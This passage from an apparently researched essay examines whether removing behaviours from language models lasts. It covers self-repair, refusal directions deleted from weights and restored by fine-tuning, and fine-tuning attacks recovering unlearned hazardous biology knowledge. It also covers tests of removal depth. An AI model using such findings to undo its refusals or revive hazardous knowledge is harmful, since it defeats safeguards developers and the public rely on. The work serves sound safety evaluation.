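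McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. In the middle of the network, this usually lowered the score of the model's preferred answer by much less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost information they rely on. Later parts of the network changed what they contributed, which restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer had contributed 1 point to the score, disabling it lowered the score by only about 0.3.

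The restoration came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before, and from some of the later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but now lowered it less. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of causing such repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that have backups.

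*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), several model families, and ordinary text from the web and elsewhere. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct contribution to the score. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

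Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and more than offset the loss from removal on another, so that the model did better without the head.

Much of the effect may come from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before calculating the scores, a network divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Disabling a head often makes the total smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and come out larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Without the head the score would be 14.5, but if rescaling raises it by 2% it becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The score has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps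 30% of self-repair.

The MLPs that lower the leading answer's score also compensate without being backups. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net effect is 0.3. Disabling the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small sets of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also consider that the network may have real substitutes. Several heads may be able to do a task, and the earliest one to do it may leave a signal that the task is complete. If a researcher disables that head, the signal never appears and a later head does the task instead. Some of the backup heads in GPT-2 do perform the same task in other texts, which supports this idea. However, they call it speculative and note that some basic kinds of head do not seem to have backups.

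Immediate repair is a limited concern when removing a behaviour, because it happens as soon as someone disables a part and the first test after an edit already includes its effect. When Glass and colleagues deleted the refusal direction, three Llama models still refused 1 to 8% of harmful requests, and those figures include the effect of any self-repair. Both self-repair studies measured the scores of single tokens rather than whole behaviours. Their results are a reason not to judge a part's importance by what happens when developers disable it, but they do not show an unwanted behaviour coming back.

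### Recovery through further training

A network can compensate much more when it is trained. Glass and colleagues tested whether an edit to the weights survives the kind of fine-tuning that users routinely do. They edited the refusal direction in five models with between 3 and 14 billion weights, deleting it in three Llama models and weakening it by different amounts at different layers in the other two. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two separate ways.

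One was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of the collection consists of refusals, which would be about 260 of these examples. The other was reinforcement learning on prompts from an Anthropic dataset, with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. Neither dataset was chosen to restore refusals.

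They measured how much of the edit's effect on behaviour remained with a quantity called preservation, P. If R is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model refuses, then

P = (R_original − R_fine-tuned) / (R_original − R_edited).

P is 1 if the fine-tuned model refuses as rarely as the edited one, and 0 if it refuses as often as the original. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the requests before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after supervised fine-tuning. So P = (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47, and the edit had lost slightly more than half of its effect.

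| Model | Original refusal rate | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | P after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
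| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of the two training methods, because the data and settings also differed.

SOLAR's negative value is partly due to the choice of baseline. The same supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of an unedited SOLAR model from 0.60 to 0.79. With 0.79 as the baseline, the edited model's preservation would be (0.79 − 0.62) / (0.79 − 0.04), or about 0.23. For the other four models, the training hardly changed the unedited refusal rate, so the choice of baseline makes little difference there.

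The obvious explanation for the returning refusals would be that training had put back what the edit took out. Glass and colleagues tested this with a second quantity, the vector recovery ratio ρ. For a matrix of weights W and the refusal direction d, the row of numbers dᵀW records how strongly each input makes the matrix write along d. Writing ‖dᵀW‖ for the length of that row,

ρ = (‖dᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

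Complete deletion reduces ‖dᵀW_edited‖ to zero. If the original length was 10 and fine-tuning brings it back to 0.1, ρ is 0.01, meaning that 1% of the direction's strength has returned. For refusal, the average after supervised fine-tuning was 1%. Over all 20 runs, including a second set of edits described below, the average was 0.4%, and no run exceeded 2%.

Even these small values overstate how far training undid the edit, because the length of the row also grows if training makes the matrix write along d in response to different inputs from before. Glass and colleagues therefore measured how much of the change in the weights pointed straight back towards the original weights. By this measure, fine-tuning had reversed 0.09% of the edit on average. Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction. But in the runs with complete deletion, the new pattern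 along d was almost at right angles to the old one, with a mean cosine of 0.071.

Checking the weights would therefore have shown the deletion almost intact, even though the model had gone back to refusing most harmful requests. Across the 20 runs, the return of the behaviour did not correlate significantly with the return of the direction.

### Pressure from the training data

Glass and colleagues think the amount of recovery depends on how strongly the training data counteract the edit. They tested this with a second edit, which strengthened a direction for brief answers and cut the average response to a set of prompts from 108 tokens to 61. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, which contains few examples that directly counteract brevity, brought the average to 69 tokens. P was 0.73, compared with 0.31 for the refusal edit.

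The average hides differences between models, however. The three Llama models' answers stayed short or became shorter, while SOLAR's returned to their original length and Qwen3-14B's recovered most of the difference. Qwen's recovery amounts to only about ten tokens because its answers were short to begin with, but SOLAR's complete reversal does not fit the explanation well. Two edits and one dataset for each kind of training are also too few to show how recovery depends on pressure. The researchers acknowledge that this would require varying the share of refusals in the training data while keeping the rest the same.

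The researchers did not identify what took over from the deleted direction. Training may have strengthened an existing pathway or built a new one. They suspect that the recovered refusals no longer depend on d, but they did not test this by deleting the direction again at run time, which would be like applying a knockdown to a knockout. If the refusals survived a second deletion, they would have to come from elsewhere. If they disappeared, the faint new pattern along d would be producing them. The second outcome is plausible because the researchers measured only the matrices that write to the running total, and training could also have made later layers more sensitive to a weak signal.

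The experiment also does not distinguish compensation from learning afresh. About 260 examples of refusals might be enough to teach a capable model to refuse even if it had never done so. Glass and colleagues did not test such a model for comparison, and many tests of unlearning are hard to interpret for the same reason.

There is better evidence that training can build alternative pathways when it is designed to. Glass and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on protecting refusals from being edited out. Yu and colleagues trained a model while simulating the deletion of its refusal direction, and Shairah and colleagues used fine-tuning to spread the refusal signal more widely. Both methods blocked steering attacks even though the original direction was still there. It is still a hypothesis that routine fine-tuning builds such pathways by accident.

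In all of this work, the behaviour that returned was one developers would normally want. Glass and colleagues chose refusal because it is well studied and easy to measure. The result applies to unwanted behaviour only if later training data similarly favour that behaviour. A developer who edited out flattery would have reason to worry, since ordinary collections of helpful answers probably contain some flattering ones. They are less likely to contain detailed knowledge of a virus.

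### How far the analogy goes

In the cells that El-Brolosy and colleagues studied, compensation begins when the cell destroys faulty messenger RNA. This triggers an inherited response in which related genes become more active, whether or not the animal needs the lost function. In mouse cells with a mutated *β-Actin* gene, for example, a related actin gene was more active than normal, and it stayed that way after researchers restored the missing protein.

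Networks have no known counterpart to that trigger. Editing one matrix does not cause the other weights to change, and all the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model. Training then changes them according to the errors or rewards on its own data. If those data never require the missing behaviour, training does not directly favour restoring it, although it could still return as a side effect of other changes. We therefore cannot infer whether a network will compensate for a particular edit from the fact that a cell compensates for a particular mutation.

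Other forms of genetic compensation are closer matches. The immediate repair that McGrath and colleagues found resembles a genetic feedback loop in which RPL22 normally suppresses a related gene, which becomes active when RPL22 is gone. Similarly, a backup head may stay idle until the usual head fails.

Fine-tuning is more like selection over generations, because it changes a network according to which outputs the training rewards, as selection changes a population according to which variants do well. El-Brolosy and Stainier note that yeast with a disabled gene can accumulate mutations in other genes that partly or fully make up for the loss. Something similar may have happened in the *slc25a46* fish. Most of the fish that Buglo and colleagues first treated died before adulthood, so the survivors that founded the mutant line may have carried helpful variants of other genes. The researchers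 found no sign that the fish were destroying the faulty messenger RNA, so the usual trigger for compensation is unlikely here.

The analogy is most useful as a source of experiments. Geneticists learned not to infer a gene's function from a healthy knockout, and devised a control to find out why the knockout was healthy. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to an edited network without assuming that networks and organisms compensate in the same way.

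### Whether deeper interventions provoke compensation

Permanently changing the *egfl7* gene triggered compensation, but the temporary treatment did not. If this were a general rule that also held for neural networks, it would weaken the argument for deeper intervention, because the interventions that destroy the machinery behind a behaviour would be the ones that also trigger a replacement.

Even in genetics, deeper intervention does not always provoke compensation. The *egfl7* gene was disabled more thoroughly in the mutant that made no defective RNA, and this prevented the compensation. Immediate repair in neural networks is not specific to deep interventions either. McGrath and colleagues found it after altering activations at run time, with the weights unchanged.

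Compensation through training is connected to depth, but for a practical reason. An edit to the weights stays in place during all later training, so every example that calls for the missing behaviour pushes the network to find another way of producing it. Run-time steering can be turned off during training, so the original mechanism keeps producing the behaviour and the network does not have to learn a substitute. Afterwards, the operator can measure the direction again, in case it has moved, and resume steering. For this reason, Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering over a permanent edit where the operator has the necessary access. This advantage would be lost if steering stayed on during training, because the network could learn to work around it, as the model trained by Yu and colleagues did.

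The shallower method may therefore persist better for a company that runs its own models and keeps fine-tuning them, but not for one that publishes the weights.

With data filtering, pretraining itself can form another route to the same behaviour from the remaining text, as seems to have happened in the filtered model of Tice and colleagues. This differs from deleting part of a trained network, where later training can work around the deleted part.

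Premise 4 can therefore fail for a removal that looks complete in the weights. Deleting the refusal direction should have left only *b*, the effort of building the behaviour from nothing, and *s*, the effort of getting it from a substitute. The smaller of these was low, since one round of routine training with about 260 refusals among its examples brought the average refusal rate back from 6% to 61%. The experiment does not show how much durability the deletion gained over a shallower removal, because Glass and colleagues did not give the same training to models that had only been fine-tuned to stop refusing. There is therefore no figure for *r*, the effort of reviving the old machinery.

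## What complete removal would require, and how to test for it

No single test can show that a behaviour has been permanently removed. Inspecting the weights, for example, would have missed the refusals that returned in the experiment by Glass and colleagues. Geneticists have had the same problem with their treatments, and zebrafish researchers have agreed on what counts as proof.

### A standard of proof from zebrafish

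In 2017 Stainier and colleagues published guidelines on when to believe a morpholino experiment. Earlier guidelines had asked for careful controls, but morpholinos that passed these controls could still cause worse defects than mutations in the same genes.

Under the new guidelines, researchers should compare the knockdown with a mutant. If the two look the same, the morpholino is acceptable for studying that defect, but researchers must repeat the comparison for a new defect or a new way of measuring the old one. If the two differ, they should knock the gene down in a mutant that already lacks it, as in the experiments on *egfl7* and *pkm*. If the morpholino causes any further defect in that mutant, it is not acceptable.

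Stainier and colleagues also ask for two different reagents against the same gene, a range of doses, records of penetrance and expressivity, and, where possible, assessors who don't know which animals were treated. In a rescue experiment, the researcher adds RNA that the morpholino cannot bind. If the defect disappears, the researcher repeats the experiment with RNA that encodes no working protein, which should not remove the defect.

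The guidelines drop an older control, in which researchers injected a morpholino together with an artificial messenger RNA for a glowing protein and checked that the glow faded. It generally did, but this didn't show whether the morpholino blocked the animal's own messenger RNA. An unlearning test has a similar weakness if it only uses the question format that the unlearning targeted.

The review *Zebrafish Models of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* endorses the guidelines and states that it is equally important to confirm that a mutation has abolished the gene's function, now that mutants are the standard for comparison.

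### Five conditions that can fail separately

For a network, complete removal would require all five of the conditions below.

| Condition | Test | Counterpart in genetics |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is absent in all contexts | Try many different cues | Recording penetrance |
| Relearning costs as much as for a model that never had the behaviour | Compare relearning curves with a never-taught model | Comparing a knockdown with a mutant |
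| No intact machinery remains inside | Inspect the activations, and restore the removed part | Checking for residual protein, and rescue |
| No other pathway restores the behaviour under ordinary training | Train on unrelated data, then reapply the edit | Knockdown in a knockout |
| Unrelated abilities survive | Test other subjects, near and far | Checking for off-target effects |

A model can meet some of these conditions but not others. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a Yi-6B model that had unlearned a set of facts by gradient ascent. Rounding its weights, using hostile prompts and giving it examples in the prompt did not bring the facts back, but retraining did. The bilingual network that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate an English-only one behaved as if it knew no Korean, and failed only the test of how fast it relearned the language.

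### Bounding the worst case

Trying many cues can reveal that a behaviour survives but cannot prove that it has gone. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour a tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. They suggest also testing language models with changes to the activations or weights, even if users will only be able to write prompts, by analogy with engineers who design buildings for several times the expected load.

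Researchers used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those in 60 of the 65 models.

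The gap between the two kinds of attack could be large. The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, and circuit breaking lowered this to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

Fine-tuning attacks gave a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but the exceptions show that it is not a guaranteed limit. All the models came from a single Llama model, and Che and colleagues had no comparison model that had never been taught the subject. Still, 16 steps of fine-tuning probably revived knowledge rather than taught it, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 10,000 steps on the same subject.

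### The relearning ratio

The relearning ratio reduces the comparison between two relearning curves to a single number:

relearning ratio = N_treated / N_never,

where N_treated is the number of training tokens the treated model needs to reach a chosen score, and N_never is the number a never-taught model needs to reach the same score. Suppose the treated model needs 2 million tokens and the never-taught model needs 20 million. The ratio is 0.1, so reviving the behaviour takes a tenth of the work of building it. Complete removal requires a ratio of about 1. The ratio can also exceed 1, as it did in the DETER experiment, where a model trained against medicine needed about 20 times as many tokens as a filtered one.

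The ratio depends on the chosen score. A treated model might reach 40% accuracy in 100 steps and 60% in 3,000, while a never-taught model needs 1,000 and 4,000. The ratio is then 0.1 at 40% accuracy and 0.75 at 60%, so researchers should publish both models' learning curves.

The ratio depends even more on which never-taught model is used for comparison. Rathi and Radford compared one RMU model with three models trained on filtered data, and their figures give a different ratio for each.

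| Reference model | Tokens it needed, relative to the RMU model | Relearning ratio of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filtered out | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| Tokens masked | 3 times | 0.33 |
| Tokens removed | 13 times | 0.08 |

RMU gave two thirds of the protection of never teaching the subject when compared with a model trained on filtered documents, but less than a tenth when compared with a model trained with token removal. The document filter left medical sentences in otherwise harmless pages, so the first reference model learned some medicine, which makes RMU look better than it should. The token-removal model was closer to knowing no medicine, but it also trained on passages full of blank markers, which may have slowed its learning for reasons unrelated to that ignorance.

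The right reference depends on the claim. A developer choosing between RMU and a document filter should compare them directly, regardless of what either model has learned, but claiming that a model effectively lacks the knowledge requires the strictest reference available.

The way researchers produce the treated model can also affect the ratio. Lee and colleagues had trained their bilingual network to copy another network's outputs, which might have changed how fast it learned. To check, they trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. This network learned Korean at nearly the same rate as the English-only network, so the bilingual network's speed must have come from its old weights.

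Results can also differ between datasets. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the unwanted images. After some relearning, the unlearned models trained on handwritten digits all produced fewer unwanted images than the retrained model, while those trained on photographs of celebrities all produced more.

Some researchers now design unlearning methods to slow relearning, as in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026). This makes relearning tests less informative, because a model may resist the kind of relearning its developers prepared it for but not another kind. Testers should withhold some of their methods, as the UK AI Security Institute did.

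### Looking for what is left

A geneticist can check a knockout by measuring how much of the protein remains. For a network, the nearest equivalent is to look for the removed knowledge in the activations. A common tool is the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities using the step that normally follows the last layer. But unlearning may only have changed how the network encodes the knowledge, in which case the logit lens fails to detect it even though it is still there.

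In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) avoid this by copying the activations into a model that may still be able to use them. Their method uses the original model, the unlearned model and a third model never trained on the facts. First they copy the third model's activations into one layer of the original and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. This fall, Δ₁, is the effect of lacking the knowledge at that layer. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ₂. The share of the knowledge erased at that layer is Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1. Their score averages this share over layers, with more weight on layers with a larger Δ₁.

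In one example, researchers had trained a model to say it did not know facts about a fictional author, including the genre "historical fiction". At layer 13, Δ₁ was 1.299 and Δ₂ was 0.299, so by the ratio Δ₂/Δ₁ unlearning had erased 23% of the knowledge there, compared with 100% by the logit lens. Over all layers, the figures were 21% by the ratio and 80% by the logit lens.

Lee, Kim and Jo checked their score on 30 models that had trained on such facts and 30 that had not. For a random pair with one model from each group, the score ranks the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens. A single score for a whole model can still hide large differences between types of knowledge. In another model trained to respond that it did not know, unlearning had erased 62% of the knowledge behind yes-or-no questions, but less than 5% of the knowledge behind names, titles and other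 facts. The main tests of the method so far have used small models and invented authors.

### Restoring the removed part

A rescue experiment on a network restores what the treatment removed and checks whether the behaviour returns. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that restoring some of the original activations largely brought unlearned knowledge back. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested this on three versions of one model that had been unlearned with different methods. They inserted the original model's activations partway through the computation and let the unlearned model finish. All three versions regained the original accuracy on hazardous biology, and their general knowledge hardly changed.

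This may be weak evidence, because the original model's activations could already have contained the answers. Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge this and ran a further test using a direction computed from the unlearned model alone. It recovered part of the lost accuracy, so some of the knowledge must have remained in that model. Another control would be to supply the original activations to a model that was never taught the material. If that model also answered correctly, the answers would have come from the activations.

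Sharma and Trivedi used other controls when they applied the method to refusals. With activations from its base model, a version of Llama 2 refused only 28% of the harmful requests that it responded to coherently. With random noise of the same size, it refused 98%, and with activations from unrelated text it produced mostly gibberish. Like the RNA that encodes no working protein, these controls show that the effect depends on what the researcher restores, not on the disturbance itself.

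A successful rescue supports the developer's account of which part the treatment removed. But it also shows that the rest of the mechanism still works, so it counts against complete removal. A rescue can also be misleading evidence about the cause, as Law and Sargent found with a gene whose morpholino had passed a rescue test.

### Further training, and a second deletion

Training on unrelated data should not give a behaviour to a model that never had it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this as its standard for removal and reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten material even when the new data are harmless.

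A removed behaviour can return in different ways. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased a logical clause from a network and then trained the network on unrelated clauses. The erased clause came back, and nearly all of the relevant change in the weights reversed the erasure. Glass and colleagues found almost no reversal when refusals returned. Researchers therefore have to measure whether training restored the original mechanism or produced the behaviour another way.

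A researcher can test whether an edit completely removed a direction d by deleting d again at run time, before any further training. If the removal was complete, every activation h already has dᵀh = 0, so the deletion gives h − d(dᵀh) = h and the model's outputs should not change. If they do change, the edit did not remove d completely. If the behaviour returns after further training, the same deletion tests whether it depends on d. The researcher should also delete a random direction for comparison, since any deletion might damage the model enough to disrupt the behaviour.

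### When resistance is really collapse

A model that has lost its general abilities will also resist relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for such cases by measuring how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to different kinds of text. For each weight θᵢ, they calculate

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

where L is the model's prediction error. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in that weight would have a large effect on the error. They compare these values before and after unlearning, on text about the target topic, text about neighbouring topics and general text.

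They then tried to restore hazardous knowledge to 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each treated with a different method.

| Methods | Change on target topic | Change on general text | Accuracy recovered (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | up to 0.08% | up to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

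The models in the top row recovered almost no accuracy because they had forgotten almost nothing. Those in the bottom row also recovered almost none, but they had become hundreds of times worse at predicting ordinary text. A tester who looked only at recovered accuracy could have mistaken them for the most durable removals. Che and colleagues found a similar case, in which the method most resistant to fine-tuning left its model barely fluent.

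Across the 11 models, those that changed more on the target topic tended to show more recovery (rank correlation 0.65), so a large internal change is not a sign that a removal will last. But the correlation may be largely due to the three models that barely changed and so had nothing to recover, and 11 models are too few to separate that effect from a real trend. Ataee and Triantafillou treat the measure as a way to find models that need more testing.

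Tests on neighbouring topics can also reveal damage that a broad test of ability might miss. DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, changed the model's internals more on neighbouring topics (17.8%) than on the target (7.6%). Accuracy on the neighbouring topics fell by only 6.6%, so it is unclear whether the internal change did much harm.

### What the tests leave open

A failed attempt to restore a behaviour doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone, because a stronger attempt might succeed. Deeb and Roger, for example, fully reversed one defence by searching a wider range of training settings. The same uncertainty affects the relearning ratio, since N_treated and N_never are each the least training that anyone has found sufficient. Researchers should search equally hard for efficient ways to train the treated model and the never-taught one, because searching harder on the treated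 model makes the ratio too low, and searching less hard makes it too high.

For the largest models, a reference model that was never taught the material rarely exists, but researchers have some substitutes. Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some facts and test it on others, which requires no second model. Lee, Kim and Jo found that they could rank 150 unlearned models in almost the same order without the never-taught model (a rank correlation of 0.994), although the scores then had no fixed scale. A developer can also teach a model invented facts and then remove them, using the model from before the teaching as the reference. But recently learned facts may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so this approach could make a removal method look better than it is.

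Complete removal is harder to define for propensities, because it may make no sense to speak of a model that never had one. Every chatbot has at least a slight tendency to flatter, for example. If a habit came from a known stage of training, the model from just before that stage can serve as the reference. For the goblin habit in OpenAI's models, the reference would be a model not yet trained with the reward for the Nerdy personality. Removal would be complete if the treated model mentioned goblins no more often than the reference and needed as many examples to raise the rate. A tendency that comes from pretraining as a whole has no such reference, so the developer can report how often the behaviour appears and how much training it takes to increase it, but cannot call the removal complete.

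One successful recovery shows that removal was incomplete, whatever reference is used for comparison. If every attempt fails, the developer can report the methods that testers tried and the largest budget that the removal withstood. Developers can also rank treatments by running the same tests on all of them, which is often enough to choose between them.

### An experiment at all four depths

The evidence on depth comes mostly from studies that compare two or three methods on different models and behaviours. A direct test would apply all four depths to one behaviour in one model. A suitable behaviour would be harmless, easy to count and absent from ordinary text, such as ending every answer with a remark about the tides. Researchers could plant it in a known set of pretraining documents and train a model with about a billion weights. Because they would know every source of the habit, they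 could also replace those documents with others and train a second model that was never taught it.

Each treatment needs a sham version that makes a similar change without targeting the habit.

| Treatment | Depth | Sham version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction against the habit | Prompt | Equally long instruction about something else |
| Deleting the habit's direction at run time | Activations | Deleting a random direction at run time |
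| Writing the same deletion into the weights | Weights | Writing the random deletion into the weights |
| Fine-tuning on answers without the habit | Weights | Fine-tuning on answers with the habit at its usual rate |
| Filtering with a realistic, imperfect classifier | Pretraining data | Dropping as many documents at random |

The test requires four versions of the pretraining data: complete, filtered, randomly thinned and never-taught. Researchers would pretrain three models on each version, for a total of 12. They should adjust the other treatments until the habit is about as rare as it is after filtering. Otherwise, a treatment's effect might last longer only because it was stronger to begin with. They should also test each treatment at several strengths.

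The researchers would first measure how often the habit appears under many different cues. They would then fine-tune every model on unrelated data and calculate how much of each treatment's effect remained, as Glass and colleagues did. For the prompt and run-time steering, they would do this once with the treatment on during training and once with it off. Next they would teach each model the habit again at several learning rates and calculate relearning ratios against the never-taught model. Finally, they would inspect the activations, reapply and reverse the edits, and test other abilities. The researchers should hide which treatment produced each answer from the people or models that judge it.

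Results should be reported separately for users who can only write prompts and for people who hold the weights. Someone with the weights can leave out an instruction or a run-time deletion, so both have a relearning ratio of zero for that person. If depth makes removal durable, the ratio should be higher for changes to the weights and close to 1 for filtering. If the fine-tuned model already has a ratio near 1, filtering can add little durability for this habit.

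Comparing the two deletions would be especially informative because they produce the same outputs until further training begins, so any later difference would come from making the change permanent. Comparing the permanent deletion with ordinary fine-tuning would also show how much durability the deletion adds, which the experiment by Glass and colleagues could not show.

A planted habit has only one source, which favours filtering. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a natural tendency such as flattery before generalising to other propensities.

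Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) comes close in one respect, by comparing prompting, steering and fine-tuning across 50 behaviours. But its prompting results come from GPT-4 and the others mainly from a much smaller Llama model, and it does not compare these methods with filtering the pretraining data.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) covers part of the deepest level of intervention. It compares models whose safety measures began at different points in pretraining, testing them after harmless fine-tuning. With ordinary text generation, models were safest when the measures began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With a generation method that steers away from unsafe text, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best. A full experiment should therefore also vary when the pretraining treatment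 begins.
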